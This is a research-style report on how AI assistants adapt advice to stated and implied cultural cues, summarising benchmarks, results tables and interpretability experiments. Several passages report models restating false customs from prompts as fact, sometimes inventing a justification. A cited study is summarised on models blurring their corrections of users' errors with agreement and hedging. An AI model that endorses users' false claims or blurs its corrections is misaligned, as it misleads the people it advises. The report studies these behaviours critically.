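# Stated and implied cultural background in AI advice

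## What counts as a stated cue and what counts as an implied one

Many people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini personal questions about health, money, work and family. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied chat histories donated by 300 users in the United States and Europe and found that users treated ChatGPT as an adviser in 47.6% of exchanges. Good advice depends partly on where a person lives and what the people around them expect. Some users state their cultural background by naming their country, religion or ethnicity, while others only imply it through a name, a city, a festival or the language they write in.

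Many people suspect that AI assistants give stereotyped answers when users state their country and ignore it when users only hint at it. Researchers have tested parts of this in controlled experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026. Their terminology varies, so this section begins with definitions.

### One question in five versions

Suppose a user has a job offer abroad and parents who object, and asks an assistant whether to accept. The question could reach the model in any of these forms:

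- The user writes in English and gives no sign of a background.
- The user writes in English, signs as Karthik, mentions a sister called Lakshmi and says the family home is in Chennai, a city in southern India.
- The user writes in Tamil, the main language of Chennai, and mentions no names or places.
- The user writes in English and adds "I am from India."
- The user writes in English, and a separate instruction tells the model to answer as an average person born in India.

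The *default answer* is the model's answer to a prompt with no cultural cue. *Adaptation* is any change, good or bad, that a cultural cue causes in that answer. In a *stated cue*, users name their own country, religion or ethnicity, as in "I am from India". *Implied cues*, such as the names, the city and the Tamil, suggest a background without naming it. Many papers call these two kinds of cue "explicit" and "implicit". The last version contains a *persona instruction*, which tells the model to answer as a member of a group.

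Whether a cue is stated or implied depends on its wording, not on how much information it gives. "Chennai" gives more information about the user's surroundings than "India" does, but it still counts as implied. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *CCBENCH*, a test of health advice. They delete sentences like "I am from [country]" from their simulated conversations and keep greetings such as "Namaste" and remarks such as "I eat halal food". The halal remark is a hard case because it points to Islam about as clearly as a remark can without naming it. But the user states a custom, so the religion is still implied.

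Other researchers use a series of increasingly explicit cues. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, start with a bare question, then add a chat with local detail removed ("an online platform"). They next include one or two implied cues, such as a French shop or a French phone-number format. The most explicit cue is "I am from [country]". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use "I live in [X]" as their stated cue, which is a slightly different claim because people can live in a country they are not from.

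A cue can also come from outside the user's message. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect and past conversations with a label such as "User is a Black male", which the prompt presents as a stored memory. The label is as explicit as any stated cue, but it is written in the third person, and the user may never have typed it.

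### Advising an Indian and imitating one

"I am from India" and the persona instruction both contain the word "India", but the first tells the model who is asking, while the second tells it whom to imitate. When the user says where they are from, the model's job is still to advise. Taken literally, the persona instruction calls for whatever an average Indian would say about the job offer. A pollster might want that, but the user probably wants advice from someone who understands their situation, and such an adviser need not share the average Indian's opinions. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the research along the same line, into role-playing, where the model is given a persona, and personalization, where the persona belongs to the user.

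Researchers developed persona instructions largely to simulate people, especially survey respondents. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes them as a tool for reproducing the viewpoints and behaviour of any person or group a researcher wants to study. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) simulated individual respondents, specifying each one's sex and home region, such as Cairo or Alexandria.

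*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) gave the version that names only a country its usual label, "cultural prompting". The researchers put ten questions from international values surveys to five GPT models that OpenAI had released between 2020 and 2024. They first told each model that it was "an average human being", then that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country, repeating the second prompt for 107 countries and territories. They plotted the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart of national values with one axis from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. They measured cultural bias as the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's real point. Cultural prompting had worked poorly in an earlier test on GPT-3, but it brought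 the newer models closer to most countries, so Tao and colleagues recommended it as an easy remedy that anyone could type.

Researchers still use the technique, with more careful wording. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and averages over near-synonyms such as "typical person", in case the exact phrase matters. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) has one prompt that asks for the values of a culture while "avoiding stereotypes", and another that tells the model to simulate a single respondent from it. The term "cultural prompting" has also come to include stated cues without a persona, as when Veselovsky and colleagues use it for "I live in [X]". Readers who see a claim that cultural prompting works, or that it stereotypes, should check whether the researchers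 tested a persona or a stated cue.

### What a stated cue adds to the facts

The question about the job makes sense without "I am from India", so listeners would normally take a user's decision to add it as a sign that it matters. A stated cue therefore gives a fact about the user and also suggests that the user wants it taken into account. An implied cue may give only the fact. Someone may write in Tamil because they think in Tamil, and people sign their names without necessarily meaning to draw attention to their background.

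Miao and colleagues give a formula that helps to separate the two. They borrow from linguistics the idea of a "pragmatic speaker", who picks the words that this particular listener will understand best. If X is the conversation so far, B the user's background and y the answer, the model should in principle compute

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) · P(B | X).

The formula weights the answer that would suit each background by how likely that background is. A message in Tamil spreads the second factor, P(B | X), over India, Sri Lanka, Singapore and a large diaspora, while "I am from India" puts nearly all the weight on one country. The statement also hints at how far the answer should adapt to that background, and this hint has to enter through the first factor, P(y | X, B). The hint hardly matters for the measurement units that Miao and colleagues mainly study, since a French user wants Celsius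 whether or not she mentioned France. It matters more for questions such as whether to defer to one's parents.

The distinction affects how to read the *stated–implied gap*, the difference in cultural fit between answers to stated cues and answers to implied ones. Veselovsky and colleagues call it the explicit–implicit localization gap. On a factual question with a local answer, a gap looks like a failure to use available knowledge. On a family dilemma, it is more ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the Tamil, or it may have detected the Tamil and reasonably not treated it as a request for culturally specific advice.

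A stated cue doesn't always suggest that the user wants advice to reflect their background. A user may mention India only because of visa rules. Memory features, which let an assistant carry details from one chat into later ones, make this problem worse. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. If a user mentions their nationality while filling in a form in January and the system stores it, the assistant will have that detail when the user asks about their parents in June, even though the user didn't bring it up for that question.

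### Three questions about the answer

An answer may change when a cue is present, but in the wrong direction, or in the right direction but by the wrong amount for the person asking. To illustrate with invented numbers, let 0 stand for advice to ignore the parents and 10 for advice to obey them. Suppose the default answer is 3, and Indians on average would put the best advice at 5.

If the answer to the Tamil version stays at 3, nothing has changed. If "I am from India" moves the answer to 1, it has moved in the wrong direction. If the answer moves to 9, the direction is right but the change is far too large. This is called *caricature*, which means adaptation that makes a group look more different from others, or closer to its stereotype, than its members are.

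An answer of 5 matches the average Indian exactly, but it may still be poor advice. If an Indian user's own view is 2, the default answer of 3 is closer. An assistant that ignores the cue therefore fails the first question, but it can still do better on the third than one that adapts perfectly to the national average.

*Flattening* makes groups, or the members of one group, look more alike than they are. If Swedes average 1 and Indians 5, a model that gives both a 3 has flattened the difference between the countries. If Indian users' views span the scale, a model that gives them all a 5 has flattened the differences within the group. A model can caricature and flatten at the same time, for example by giving every Indian user a 9.

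A researcher can settle the first question by comparing answers with and without the cue. The second needs some evidence about the group. The third needs evidence about the individual, which a national average cannot supply. Varadarajan and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating individuals. Each persona accepts or rejects each of a culture's values at random, so it follows some of the culture's customs, avoids others and is neutral about the rest.

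### The yardsticks and their weak points

Researchers most often get evidence about groups from the *World Values Survey*, in which national samples around the world answer the same questions about religion, politics, family and morals. Its seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 questions based on that wave to check whether naming a country moves current models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards the answers people there gave.

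The survey's main weakness here is that it records the values of people who weren't asking for advice. One item asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. A woman in Chennai could say yes without wanting a chatbot to tell her to obey her father. Similarly, Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday conversation. A close match with the survey is decent evidence that a model can reproduce a country's average opinions, but much weaker evidence about the advice it gives.

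Advice in free text has no answer key, and human graders are slow, so many researchers use a *model judge*, a language model that scores other models' answers. A judge's reliability depends heavily on the question it is given. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, asked their judge only whether an answer leaned towards a given culture, and it matched human labels 95% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues asked theirs whether health advice suited a persona's customs. It agreed with their two annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports over 90% agreement with human raters on gender stereotypes, but less on racial and ethnic stereotypes, which are much closer to the subject of this report.

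Judges can also over-report stereotypes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, the full study behind OpenAI's summary, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) first told the judge which answer had gone to which group. The judge labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups from the judge reduced the problem.

### How often users say where they are from

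There are few data on this. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) has the most useful, drawn from the complete ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% were flagged as containing personal information. Religion accounted for 2.98% of the flagged messages (about 1% of all messages), and ethnicity and citizenship together accounted for 2.40% (about 0.8% of all messages).

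These figures are only a rough measure of stated cues. The labelling model had instructions to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them unless they clearly say otherwise, so a student's essay question about Ramadan could count as a cue to the student's religion. The figures also count messages rather than people. A user who says "I am a Christian" once in six months adds only one message to the count, so the share of users who have stated a background at some point is probably a good deal higher.

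In the American and European histories, Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of conversations. Location was the most frequent type, appearing in 12.9% of exchanges, but it can be a stated country or only a city. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sorted 5,000 English-language conversations by sensitive topic and put only 0.7% under politics and religion combined, though users can discuss these topics without describing themselves.

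Names reach assistants more often. Eloundou and colleagues report that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats in October 2024, and that the name was the most common single memory. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had stored names for 63% of the participants for whom it had saved any memories. But a name in a chat may belong to a character in a story, as Mireshghallah and colleagues note, and even the user's real name is an unreliable guide to culture. Pawar and colleagues point to immigrants and mixed families, where a person's name and upbringing come from different places.

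Implied cues of some kind must be far more common than stated ones, if only because every message is in some language. Varadarajan and colleagues say that users seldom declare their heritage, but give no count. Zaman and Garimella come closest to measuring the cues that remain when users don't declare it. They removed the messages in which users described themselves, and a language model could still identify the right country for most users, although it misidentified the country of about half the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain.

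## What changes when a country is named, and when a custom is stated

Users can indicate their culture in a question by naming a country or describing a custom. If they name a country, the model has to recall what people there do, whereas describing a custom gives the model a specific claim, which may be false.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) separated these effects using CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries. They took the customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian online guide to national cultures, and had a language model turn each one into a short scene with a question. They tested three open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

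### One gift, eight prompts

In one scene, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. Cultural Atlas' *Indonesian Culture* lists a custom of not opening gifts immediately, so the documented answer for Indonesia is to set the present aside. The researchers could add several pieces of information to the scene:

- The country: "This interaction takes place in Indonesia."
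- The true custom: people do not open gifts immediately.
- A false custom, which reverses the true one: people open gifts immediately.
- A value, meaning a general priority that doesn't say what to do. The gift scene has none, but a Thai scene about a colleague's faulty project plan comes with the value of not harming or offending others.

Each model answered a multiple-choice question about whether to open the gift now or later, and also wrote advice freely. Two model judges labelled the free advice aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the documented custom. The judges weren't shown what the prompt had contained. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time, and where they differed the judge was usually stricter, so the scores for free advice are probably a little low.

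The table gives the percentage of free-form advice that was aligned, with multiple-choice accuracy in brackets. Rows that include a value cover only the 3,495 scenarios that have one.

| Added to the scene | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 (69.9) | 40.4 (77.8) | 51.9 (75.9) |
| Country | 58.2 (75.6) | 63.2 (83.7) | 74.5 (87.3) |
| Value | 64.3 (81.6) | 60.8 (94.1) | 75.1 (93.4) |
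| True custom | 76.0 (85.6) | 77.4 (97.8) | 82.4 (95.3) |
| Country and value | 75.9 (85.4) | 77.8 (93.5) | 88.8 (95.5) |
| Country and true custom | 92.6 (93.4) | 93.1 (98.1) | 95.5 (98.3) |
| Country, value and true custom | 93.2 (94.7) | 91.8 (98.9) | 98.1 (99.5) |
| Country and false custom | 17.6 (36.0) | 16.2 (29.1) | 42.9 (44.0) |

### The default is Anglophone

Without cultural information, the models gave free-form advice that fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the model. Arif and colleagues read 45 default answers that had gone wrong for other countries, and 44 recommended a specific behaviour that conflicted with local custom. The recommended behaviour usually followed the etiquette of a direct, punctual and egalitarian office, where colleagues use first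 names and arriving fifteen minutes late is unprofessional.

Naming the country cut the difference to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Across all countries, it raised aligned advice by 14.5 points for Llama, 22.8 for Gemma and 22.6 for Qwen, and it helped in at least 74 of the 75 countries for every model. So on matters of etiquette, naming a country changes the answer, usually in the right direction. The scores are weaker evidence of whether the change is the right size, because the judges could mark an answer down for overgeneralising but weren't comparing it with the preferences of a particular host.

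Part of the Anglophone advantage may come from using the Cultural Atlas as the standard. The Atlas has an Australian readership, and its Indonesian page explains the local attitude to time by comparing it with an Australian's. Such a guide has good reason to record the foreign customs that would surprise Australians, which are the ones a model that defaults to Anglophone norms would miss. But the measurements inside the models, which don't depend on the judges, also point to an American default, so the choice of standard is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

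### Choosing an answer is easier than writing one

Naming the country raised multiple-choice accuracy by only 5.7 points for Llama, 5.9 for Gemma and 11.4 for Qwen. The models had less room to improve, since guessing scores 50% and they already scored 70% or more with no cultural information.

Multiple-choice scores also overstate how well a model's advice fits a culture. The two options reveal that the question is about when to open the gift. Free-form advice might tell the host to thank the guest and admire the wrapping without saying when to open it. When the prompt named the country and the models picked the right option, their free-form advice on the same scene fit the culture only 64.7% of the time for Llama, 69.3% for Gemma and 81.1% for Qwen.

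Arif and colleagues read 60 partially aligned answers. The most common problem was omission, with 36 answers that were accurate about the country but left out the custom in question. For example, Gemma's answer for a Hungarian with a free weekend listed thermal baths, museums and walks. It didn't mention family, although free time revolves around family in the documented custom.

The comparison between the tasks has two weaknesses. First, the multiple-choice task included an instruction to consider the relevant cultural norms, and the free task did not. Second, unaligned advice isn't necessarily terrible, as when a Hungarian is told about thermal baths. The gap is good evidence that models often have information about customs they don't mention, but it doesn't show that all of the unaligned advice would be harmful.

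### A country, a value or a custom

Stating a value helped about as much as naming a country. In the scenarios that have a value, when the models were given only the country, Llama gave aligned advice 62.9% of the time, Gemma 69.4% and Qwen 77.4%. Only Llama did slightly better when given the value instead. Giving both worked better, raising scores by 8.4 to 13.0 points over the country alone.

One of the Sudanese scenes suggests why. When asked who should represent a company in Sudan, Llama listed language skills and industry expertise. Once the prompt added that authority and status matter, it recommended a senior, respected figure. The value indicated which of the things Llama associates with Sudan were relevant, without containing the answer itself. A language model wrote the values from the customs, so some of them could have given the answer away. But even where the value and the custom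 shared no meaningful words, adding the value gained 6.6 to 11.1 points.

Stating the true custom helped most, as expected, since it nearly gives the answer. But the models often rejected the custom when the prompt named no country. When a custom from outside the Anglophone countries conflicted with a model's default answer, the model followed it only 61% to 67% of the time without a named country, compared with 88% to 92% with one. For example, when told that most people point with their chin, Gemma called the question a trick and said that people point with a finger. When the prompt also mentioned Samoa, Gemma recommended pointing with the chin.

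This helps people who state their country. If someone describes an unfamiliar custom without saying where it comes from, the assistant may ignore or dispute it. But the benchmark may exaggerate this risk, because its prompts present customs as general claims, such as "most people point with their chin", which is false of people in general. A user would more likely write "in my family we point with our chins", which leaves much less to dispute.

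### When the stated custom is false

Naming the country also makes a false custom more harmful to the advice Llama and Gemma give. Adding the country's name to a prompt with a false custom lowered aligned advice by 10.6 points for Llama and 8.6 for Gemma, but made almost no difference for Qwen. This suggests that Llama and Gemma weren't checking the custom against what they had learned about the country, because the name should then have helped. With both the country and a false custom in the prompt, aligned advice fell to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen, all lower than with no cultural information. All three models' multiple-choice accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so the false custom was steering them to the wrong option.

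The answers seldom showed any doubt. Given only the country, Llama correctly said that it is polite in Sweden to decline a second helping, but when the prompt stated the opposite, it said that declining is impolite. Gemma restated the false custom as a fact in 85.2% of its answers, Llama in 75.3% and Qwen in 58.2%. Llama sometimes also invented a reason, for example that men in Spain don't shake hands with the left hand because people there consider it unclean. Qwen more often attributed the custom to the prompt, which at least lets the user see where it came from.

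The way the prompt presented the false custom made a large difference, even with the custom's wording unchanged:

| Presentation of the false custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Stated plainly after the country | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| Attributed to hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Stated before the country | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
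| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

These are percentages of aligned advice on a smaller sample of 400 scenarios, or 200 for Qwen. When the source appeared to be a guide, Qwen did no better than the other two. An assistant that looks up customs on the web could have the same problem if it finds a bad page.

Users who repeat a stereotype about their own country therefore risk having the assistant appear to endorse it in its advice. If they say they aren't sure, the assistant is much more likely to correct them. The size of the risk is still unclear, because the experiment's false customs reverse the true ones, while stereotypes more often exaggerate something the model already associates with the country, which may make them harder to reject. Arif and colleagues also didn't test claims such as "I'm Indonesian, and we open presents straight away". A model might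 give an insider's word the same weight as a guidebook's, and it might be right to, because users know their own families better than any guidebook does.

Larger models have a related problem. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to assess the accuracy of false statements about norms. When a statement moved a custom to another country in the same region, 41.2% to 70.9% of responses, depending on the model, accepted the error or added further wrong guidance. This test was easier than CultureLens in one respect, since the models were asked to check for accuracy. But neighbouring countries often share customs, so some of the "false" statements may be true. Liang and colleagues give the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as an example of Chinese etiquette, and the same rule holds in Japan. The models were far better at spotting local customs presented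 as universal rules, with failure rates of 1.8% to 17.1%. Across all the statements, o3-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 failed around 30% of the time, the lowest rates apart from that of one model that mostly refused the task.

Users can also miss a correction that is too gentle. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models make their corrections of users' factual errors ambiguous by mixing in agreement and hedging.

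### What happens inside the models

When a prompt states a false custom and the model answers wrongly, the model could lack the correct information, or it could have that information and follow the prompt anyway. To find out which, Arif and colleagues recorded the models' hidden states at the last position before the answer begins. A hidden state is a long list of numbers, kept for every position in the text, that each layer updates as the model processes the prompt.

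They began with the default. If h₀ is the state without a country and h_c the state after the prompt names country c, the size of the shift is

shift = ‖h_c − h₀‖ / ‖h₀‖.

A small shift means the model was already close to the state that naming the country would produce. Of the 75 countries, the United States had the smallest shift in all three models. Its shift was about half the average for non-Anglophone countries in Llama and Gemma, and about three quarters of that average in Qwen. Naming a country also tended to improve the alignment of advice more when the shift was larger, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This evidence is only correlational and was measured at one position in the text, but it fits the Anglophone default in the advice. Similarly, when frontier models rate norms with no country given, their ratings resemble their own depiction of the United States.

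The evidence on false customs is stronger because Arif and colleagues intervened in the models and watched the answers change. Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text. The researchers blocked attention from the answer to the false custom but left the rest of the prompt available. Aligned advice rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma. These results are almost the same as the 58.8% and 68.0% the models scored on the same scenarios when the prompt named the country but stated no custom.

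Most of the effect came from a narrow band of middle layers. Blocking the custom only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73% of the full improvement, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. Blocking an equally wide band later in each model had almost no effect, because by then the information had already moved from the custom to the answer.

Qwen's architecture doesn't allow this kind of blocking, so the researchers overwrote the custom's hidden states with an average from the rest of the scene. This raised aligned advice from 47.0% to 76.5% when done before layer 24 of 64, but only to 54.5% when done after layer 36.

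They then divided the scenarios by whether the model had answered correctly from the country alone. Where it had, blocking the false custom raised aligned advice from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma. Where it hadn't, aligned advice reached only 13.9% in Llama and 25.8% in Gemma. The models had therefore retained information about the country while following a claim that contradicted it. True customs affected the answer at the same depth in the model as false ones, so there was no sign of a separate route for checked claims.

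The internal states of all three models showed some conflict between a false custom and the country. To measure it, the researchers isolated a difference between the internal states for true and false customs that appears only when the prompt names the country. They then tested how well this difference predicted which answers would stick to the true custom, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.73 in Qwen but only about 0.58 in Llama and Gemma, which is consistent with Qwen's better record against false customs.

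### Training a model to reject false customs

Teaching the models more customs shouldn't help much against false claims if they already have the knowledge, and Arif and colleagues found that it made the advice worse. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on example answers) using scenarios from 67 countries and held back eight others for testing. Training on prompts that gave only the country raised aligned advice for such prompts by 4.5 to 11.8 points. But when the prompt included a false custom, aligned advice fell to 5.7% for Llama, 4.0% for Gemma and 15.3% for Qwen.

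A broader training set, which included corrections of false customs, had the opposite effect. When the stated custom was false, the share of aligned advice rose to between 85% and 93%, and it was just as high for the eight countries the models hadn't seen in training. The models had apparently learned to treat stated customs with more caution. The conflict signal also became much clearer, and the answers depended less on the stated custom.

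This caution also affected true claims. When the prompt stated a true custom, the retrained models gave aligned advice 5 to 7 points less often than the originals. The drop was much larger for personal requests, which the researchers created by rewriting false customs as the wishes of someone in the scene, such as a host in Japan who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. The original Llama recommended following the request in 74.9% of cases, and the retrained one in 25.6%. Gemma fell from 83.7% to 36.0%, and Qwen from 84.1% to 21.0%.

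This could be worse than the original fault for someone asking for advice. The retrained models apply the national custom even when the person concerned has said they want something else. A user whose family does things differently could also get advice based on the national custom.

Adding examples of genuine requests to Llama's training raised its score on requests to 100%, though this probably overstates its ability because the test requests closely resembled the training ones. After this training, Llama still gave aligned advice in about 82% of cases with a false custom. When the prompt contained a false custom and no country, the share of Llama's advice that was aligned dropped from 80.4% to 66.6%.

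### From a birthday party to a user's own life

In CultureLens, the country is the setting of the scene. "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" doesn't identify the user, who could be an Indonesian host or a Swedish guest. For etiquette, the setting usually matters more than the user's origin, because both the host and the guest need to know what people at an Indonesian party expect. "I am from Indonesia" gives the user's origin instead, which may be a poor guide to what other guests will expect if the user now lives in Stockholm. The gains from naming a country therefore show that models can retrieve local customs, but they may not carry over in full to users who state their identity, especially in personal dilemmas with no documented answer.

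The documented answers are also one reference work's account of each country. According to Cultural Atlas' *Our Process*, researchers draft each profile with the help of community members in Australia, outside experts review it, and the public broadcaster SBS gives final approval. The same page describes culture as "deeply subjective and constantly evolving". The Indonesian page has a single rule about when to open gifts, yet it gives separate gift customs for Chinese, Hindu and Muslim Indonesians. Chinese Indonesians may decline a gift two or three times before accepting it. Advice that suits one Indonesian family could therefore still count as misaligned.

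The models are small or mid-sized, and better ones have appeared since. An older benchmark, *NormAd* (2024), gives some idea of how stronger models use a country's name. In it, a model judges whether an action in a short story is socially acceptable, given a specific rule, a more general value or only a country. Singh, Pathak and colleagues reran it on seven models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026). Gemini's accuracy was 92.8% with the rule, 71.5% with the country and a value, and 65.3% with the country alone.

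Singh and colleagues trace much of this apparent loss of cultural knowledge to the test. For about 30% of the stories the correct answer is "neither", because the benchmark's creators paired the story with an irrelevant rule. When the prompt gives only a country, the model doesn't see that rule, so it can't know that the rule is irrelevant. On the stories with a yes-or-no answer, Gemini still recognised 96.2% of the acceptable actions and 91.4% of the unacceptable ones from the country alone. GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 96.5% of the acceptable actions but only 62.3% of the unacceptable ones. Some strong models can evidently judge most actions correctly from a country's name, but others may still approve many breaches of local etiquette.

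CultureLens was also entirely in English, so it can't show whether writing a question in Indonesian, without mentioning Indonesia, would have moved the models away from their Anglophone default.

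## When the only clue is the language of the question

Someone who asks for advice in Indonesian gives the assistant a cue about their background without stating it. Veselovsky and colleagues, who named the stated–implied gap in April 2025, tested how much models use that cue. Their main example is the colour of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". Japanese people speaking English tend to make the opposite mistake and say "green", though they correctly say "orange" if the question is about America. GPT-4o could therefore give the Japanese answer, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

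### Measuring the gap

Veselovsky and colleagues varied the language of each question and whether it began with "I live in [X]". For Turkey, this gives four versions:

| | No country | "I live in Turkey" |
|---|---|---|
| English | No cue | Stated cue |
| Turkish | Implied cue | Both cues |

They did the same with Russian, French and Bengali. The gap is the difference between the English question with a country and the translated question without one:

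Gap = P(y_en | c, q_en) − P(y_tr | q_tr)

In the stated version, the user asks a question in English and adds the sentence "I live in Turkey". In the implied version, the user asks the same question in Turkish without that sentence. The locally correct answer is the same in both versions, apart from the language it is written in. If a model gives that answer 90% of the time in the stated version and 55% of the time in the implied version, the gap is 35 points.

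The test has almost 12,000 two-option questions, usually with one local and one American answer. The seven models were GPT-4o and some smaller open-weight models, all now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The gap was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for Bengali in Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2's fell from 35 points at 9 billion parameters to 22 at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1's fell from 37 at 8 billion to 20 at 70 billion.

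The averages hide a large difference between types of question. These are the percentages of local answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| Question | Language only | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Which city do I probably live in? | 42.6 | 100.0 |
| Which name is probably mine? | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Local food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7 | 78.6 |
| Customs, from an existing test called CulturalBench | 75.2 | 86.0 |

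The gap was widest when the model had to guess something about the user. It was only about 11 points on CulturalBench, which has the questions closest to advice, such as where grown-up children usually live. When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions, such as "What's my name?" The analysis includes these refusals, so some of GPT-4o's gap may come from reasonable caution.

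### One local word is often enough

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried putting a single word in front of the question. For each country they chose a dish, a city, a currency and an object, such as "baklava", "Istanbul", "lira" and "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye) for Turkey. Adding one of these words, picked at random, removed most of the gap in every model and language.

Mentioning "baklava" had most of the effect of saying "I live in Turkey", even though the word doesn't name a country. This is evidence that models don't ignore all implied cues. The language of the question seems to be an unusually weak cue, perhaps because people use assistants in Turkish for many things unrelated to Turkey.

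The test makes the models' task easier. A word alone before a question is hard to miss, whereas a real user might mention baklava halfway through a long message about something else. When the clue is a city, it could also sometimes be the answer itself, since one sample question asks whether the user lives in Chicago or Istanbul.

### What stating the country does to a story

Stating the country had a drawback when the answers were longer. Veselovsky and colleagues wrote 24 open-ended prompts, including requests for a story about a boy and his kite, a recipe for a local dish and an explanation of photosynthesis. They collected 30 answers to each prompt, with and without a stated country. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

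| Model | Language only | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The answers became slightly more alike in every model. GPT-4o's change is about the size of the statistical error on each figure, so it may be due to chance. Some convergence also fits the user's request, since thirty recipes for "a local dish" should have more in common once the model has the user's location.

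The evidence on stereotypes is more worrying but also harder to interpret. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from Gemma 2 9B and picked the one that relied more on clichés about the culture, or called a tie. Stereotype scores were about 1% or less when language was the only cue, but ranged from 12.5% in Bengali to 40.3% in English, where the stated country was the United States, when the country was stated. A story about a boy and a kite that contains no local detail can hardly stereotype anyone, so the scores for language alone were bound to be low. Stating the country added cultural detail, some of it clichéd, and GPT-4o also judged those answers more faithful to the culture in all five languages.

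### Adding the country inside the model

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for a way to get local answers without the clichés. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts a model's hidden states in a chosen direction. For Turkey and Gemma 2 9B, the method works like this:

1. Write each question twice, once with "I live in Turkey" and once without.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, in one chosen layer.
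3. Average the states from the prompts with the country, average the states from the prompts without it, and subtract: v = mean(h with country) − mean(h without country).
4. Give the model a new question with no country in it. As it writes each piece of the answer, add a multiple of the vector to the hidden state in that layer: h′ = h + αv.

For the stories, α was 2 and the layer was 25. The prompt never changes, and the vector affects only the text the model generates.

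Steering recovered part of the gain from stating the country. The share of local answers rose from 42.6% to 79.7% on the city questions and from 60.7% to 73.7% on the name questions. But the share reached only 60.6% on questions about food, traditions and laws, and it barely rose on CulturalBench, from 75.2% to 76.9%. Steering therefore helped least on the questions most like requests for advice.

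The vector seems to capture something more general than a list of Turkish words. A vector made only from questions about names worked about as well on the other types of question, and one made from English prompts worked in other languages. Subtracting the vector made the answers more American.

Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the vectors from the other countries and applied the result to a country they had left out. This raised the share of local answers too, but possibly only by steering the model away from American answers. They tested this with five options from five countries, where merely avoiding the American option would give 25% local answers. Russian reached 56.5% but French only 29.2%, so the evidence for a universal "answer locally" direction is decent for some languages and weak for others.

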